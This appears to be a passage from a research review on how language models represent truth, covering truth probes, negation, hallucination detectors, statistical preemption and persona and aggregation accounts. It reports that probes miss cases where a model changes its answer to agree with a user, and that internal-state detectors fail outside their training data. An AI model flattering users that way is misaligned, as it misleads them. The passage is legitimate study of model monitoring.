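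During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between labelling what is true and labelling what sounds true, while their scores on standard tests remained stable. In a related test, the answers in the prompt happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the series. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. A single extra training step barely changed the results, so these swings are not random jitter. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that the latest stretch of training data determines which the model uses.

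The labelled statements in the prompt fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, so the model can't infer from them which one the researchers mean. Training a probe on easy facts creates the same ambiguity.

### Probes on negated and unfamiliar statements

Negation is a good test of whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were almost perfect on these sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all the true sentences as false and nearly all the false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated sentences well.

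A matching mechanism like the one in the artificial experiments would explain the reversal. If the early layers register only whether the city and the country belong together, a probe will learn to treat a match as truth. It will then reject the true statement that Paris is not in Australia, because the two do not match. Poulis and colleagues themselves attribute the reversal to surface features such as whether the sentence contains "not". They also found that the signal appears later and carries over less well when a statement takes several steps to check, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

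Negation also misleads models when they explicitly judge a text. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took examples from existing hallucination tests and added "not" so that true answers became false and false ones true. On one question-answering set, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 76.5% to 55.3%, little better than guessing. In theory, negations give a learner a label for every statement, but these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, could not use them reliably.

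A probe trained on one subject can work on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes failed almost completely when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a single probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them. So a probe may fail on a new kind of case even if the model has a general signal, because the training examples did not lead the probe to it.

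Some of this difficulty arises after pretraining. In the base version of the model, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on the cases of agreeing with a user, against 0.62 in the version trained for conversation. Ying and colleagues also changed the model's activations along the directions their probes had found. Changes along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, while changes along the general direction made it slightly worse. A model can therefore contain a signal of truth that probes can read but that has little influence on what the model says.

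Some hallucination detectors do poorly on new data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a popular benchmark that combines three tasks. In one, writing text from structured data, 86% of the answers from Llama 2 7B contained hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flags every answer in that task, regardless of its content, scored 0.71, while a leading detector based on the model's internal states scored between 0.73 and 0.75. When they trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, all the methods performed near chance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar shortcut in image captions, where several detectors relied on how late in the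 caption a word appears.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that even superficial changes to how a statement is presented weaken the separation between true and false. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with a probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia questions, the probe also worked on other datasets, except for a set of school mathematics problems. But it measures how well the model can handle a question, so it can't be used directly to judge someone else's statement.

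### Forms that never appear

The clearest experiments on whether models learn from the absence of an expected statement concern grammar. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. According to the theory of *statistical preemption*, learners notice that people keep using one form where they could have used the other, and conclude that the other is wrong.

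Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, measured how much more surprisal 14 language models assign to the unusual form than to the usual one. In Llama 2 7B, the gap was 2.4 bits per word for verbs with one dominant alternative and 0.9 bits for equally common verbs without one. Further training on text with altered frequencies shifted the gap as the theory predicts. They conclude that models learn what not to say from the competing form.

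In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) object that the gap can grow just because the usual form becomes more probable, so they measured the probability of the unusual form on its own. They trained small models on conversations between children and caregivers, after removing either every sentence of the type "she made me laugh" for a given verb or an equal number of other sentences with that verb. If "made me laugh" counts as evidence against "laughed me", removing it should make "laughed me" more probable, but it became less probable. The models seem to have learned from one form that the other is possible too, perhaps because "made the water boil" and "boiled the water" are both correct. Wang and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction only when they removed such sentences for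 all verbs at once, and that effect was weak.

The objection makes the evidence that models learn from absence much less convincing. If models treat facts as they treat verbs, a text about black ravens will make "raven 7 is black" more probable, even if that sentence is conspicuously missing from the text.

### Sources, crowds and consistency

One of the three main explanations of how models come to favour true statements is that they learn about writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to share features such as a formal style. A model that learns to recognise this group, or *persona*, can imitate it on any subject.

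Their main evidence comes from testing the language model Alpaca on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Further training on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so the training must have changed something more general than individual facts. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. The improvement may be partly an artefact, because "no" is often the right answer in this set. On a different collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

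Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial arithmetic in which each operator has a right and a wrong meaning. When two writers were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong, a small model could infer from a new writer's use of some operators how that writer would use the rest. It could not do so reliably when each writer was right about different operators. The researchers had chosen the "right" meanings at random, so although the model learned that the writers fell into two groups, it could not have learned from its data which group was right.

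Another explanation is aggregation. When many people answer the same question, their mistakes tend to differ, so the most common answer is often right even if most of the writers are wrong. Krestnikov's results with random errors fit this explanation well, and personas can't explain them because those corpora have no identifiable writers. Models trained with random errors solved 53% of problems when they always chose the likeliest next character, against 36% for models trained with a false rule. Wrong answers that differ from each other split the probability between them, which helps the correct answer rank first. Aggregation also predicts that models will repeat a shared mistake once it is common enough, and they do. But a simple vote can't explain why training on one misconception improves answers about another. For that, the model would have to give some sources more weight than others,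 which would combine aggregation with personas.

The third explanation is that truths fit together and so take less space to store, whereas unrelated errors have to be memorised one by one. Krestnikov set out to confirm this but withdrew the claim. If storage space were decisive, correct solutions should score higher against a false rule when the model must memorise more arbitrary numbers to apply that rule. With 1, 4, 16 and 64 such numbers, the correct solutions scored 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, which shows no such rise. The scores depended instead on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. Consistency may therefore still help truth against scattered mistakes, but a consistent falsehood has the same advantage.

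On all three accounts, what a model learns depends on how the falsehoods in its corpus are distributed. False statements are at best harmless in the theory of generation, but they can help in training, because they make it useful for a model to detect when a statement conflicts with what it has memorised, and they show which sources tend to be wrong together. However, the model uses this information to predict text, and after a false sentence, another falsehood may be a better prediction than a true statement.

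Labels can change whether a model imitates truthful or untruthful text, and a small number may be enough. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, true answers to about 160 questions worked as well as true answers to four times as many. This suggests that the answers activated a distinction the model had already learned. False answers shifted the model toward falsehood just as readily.
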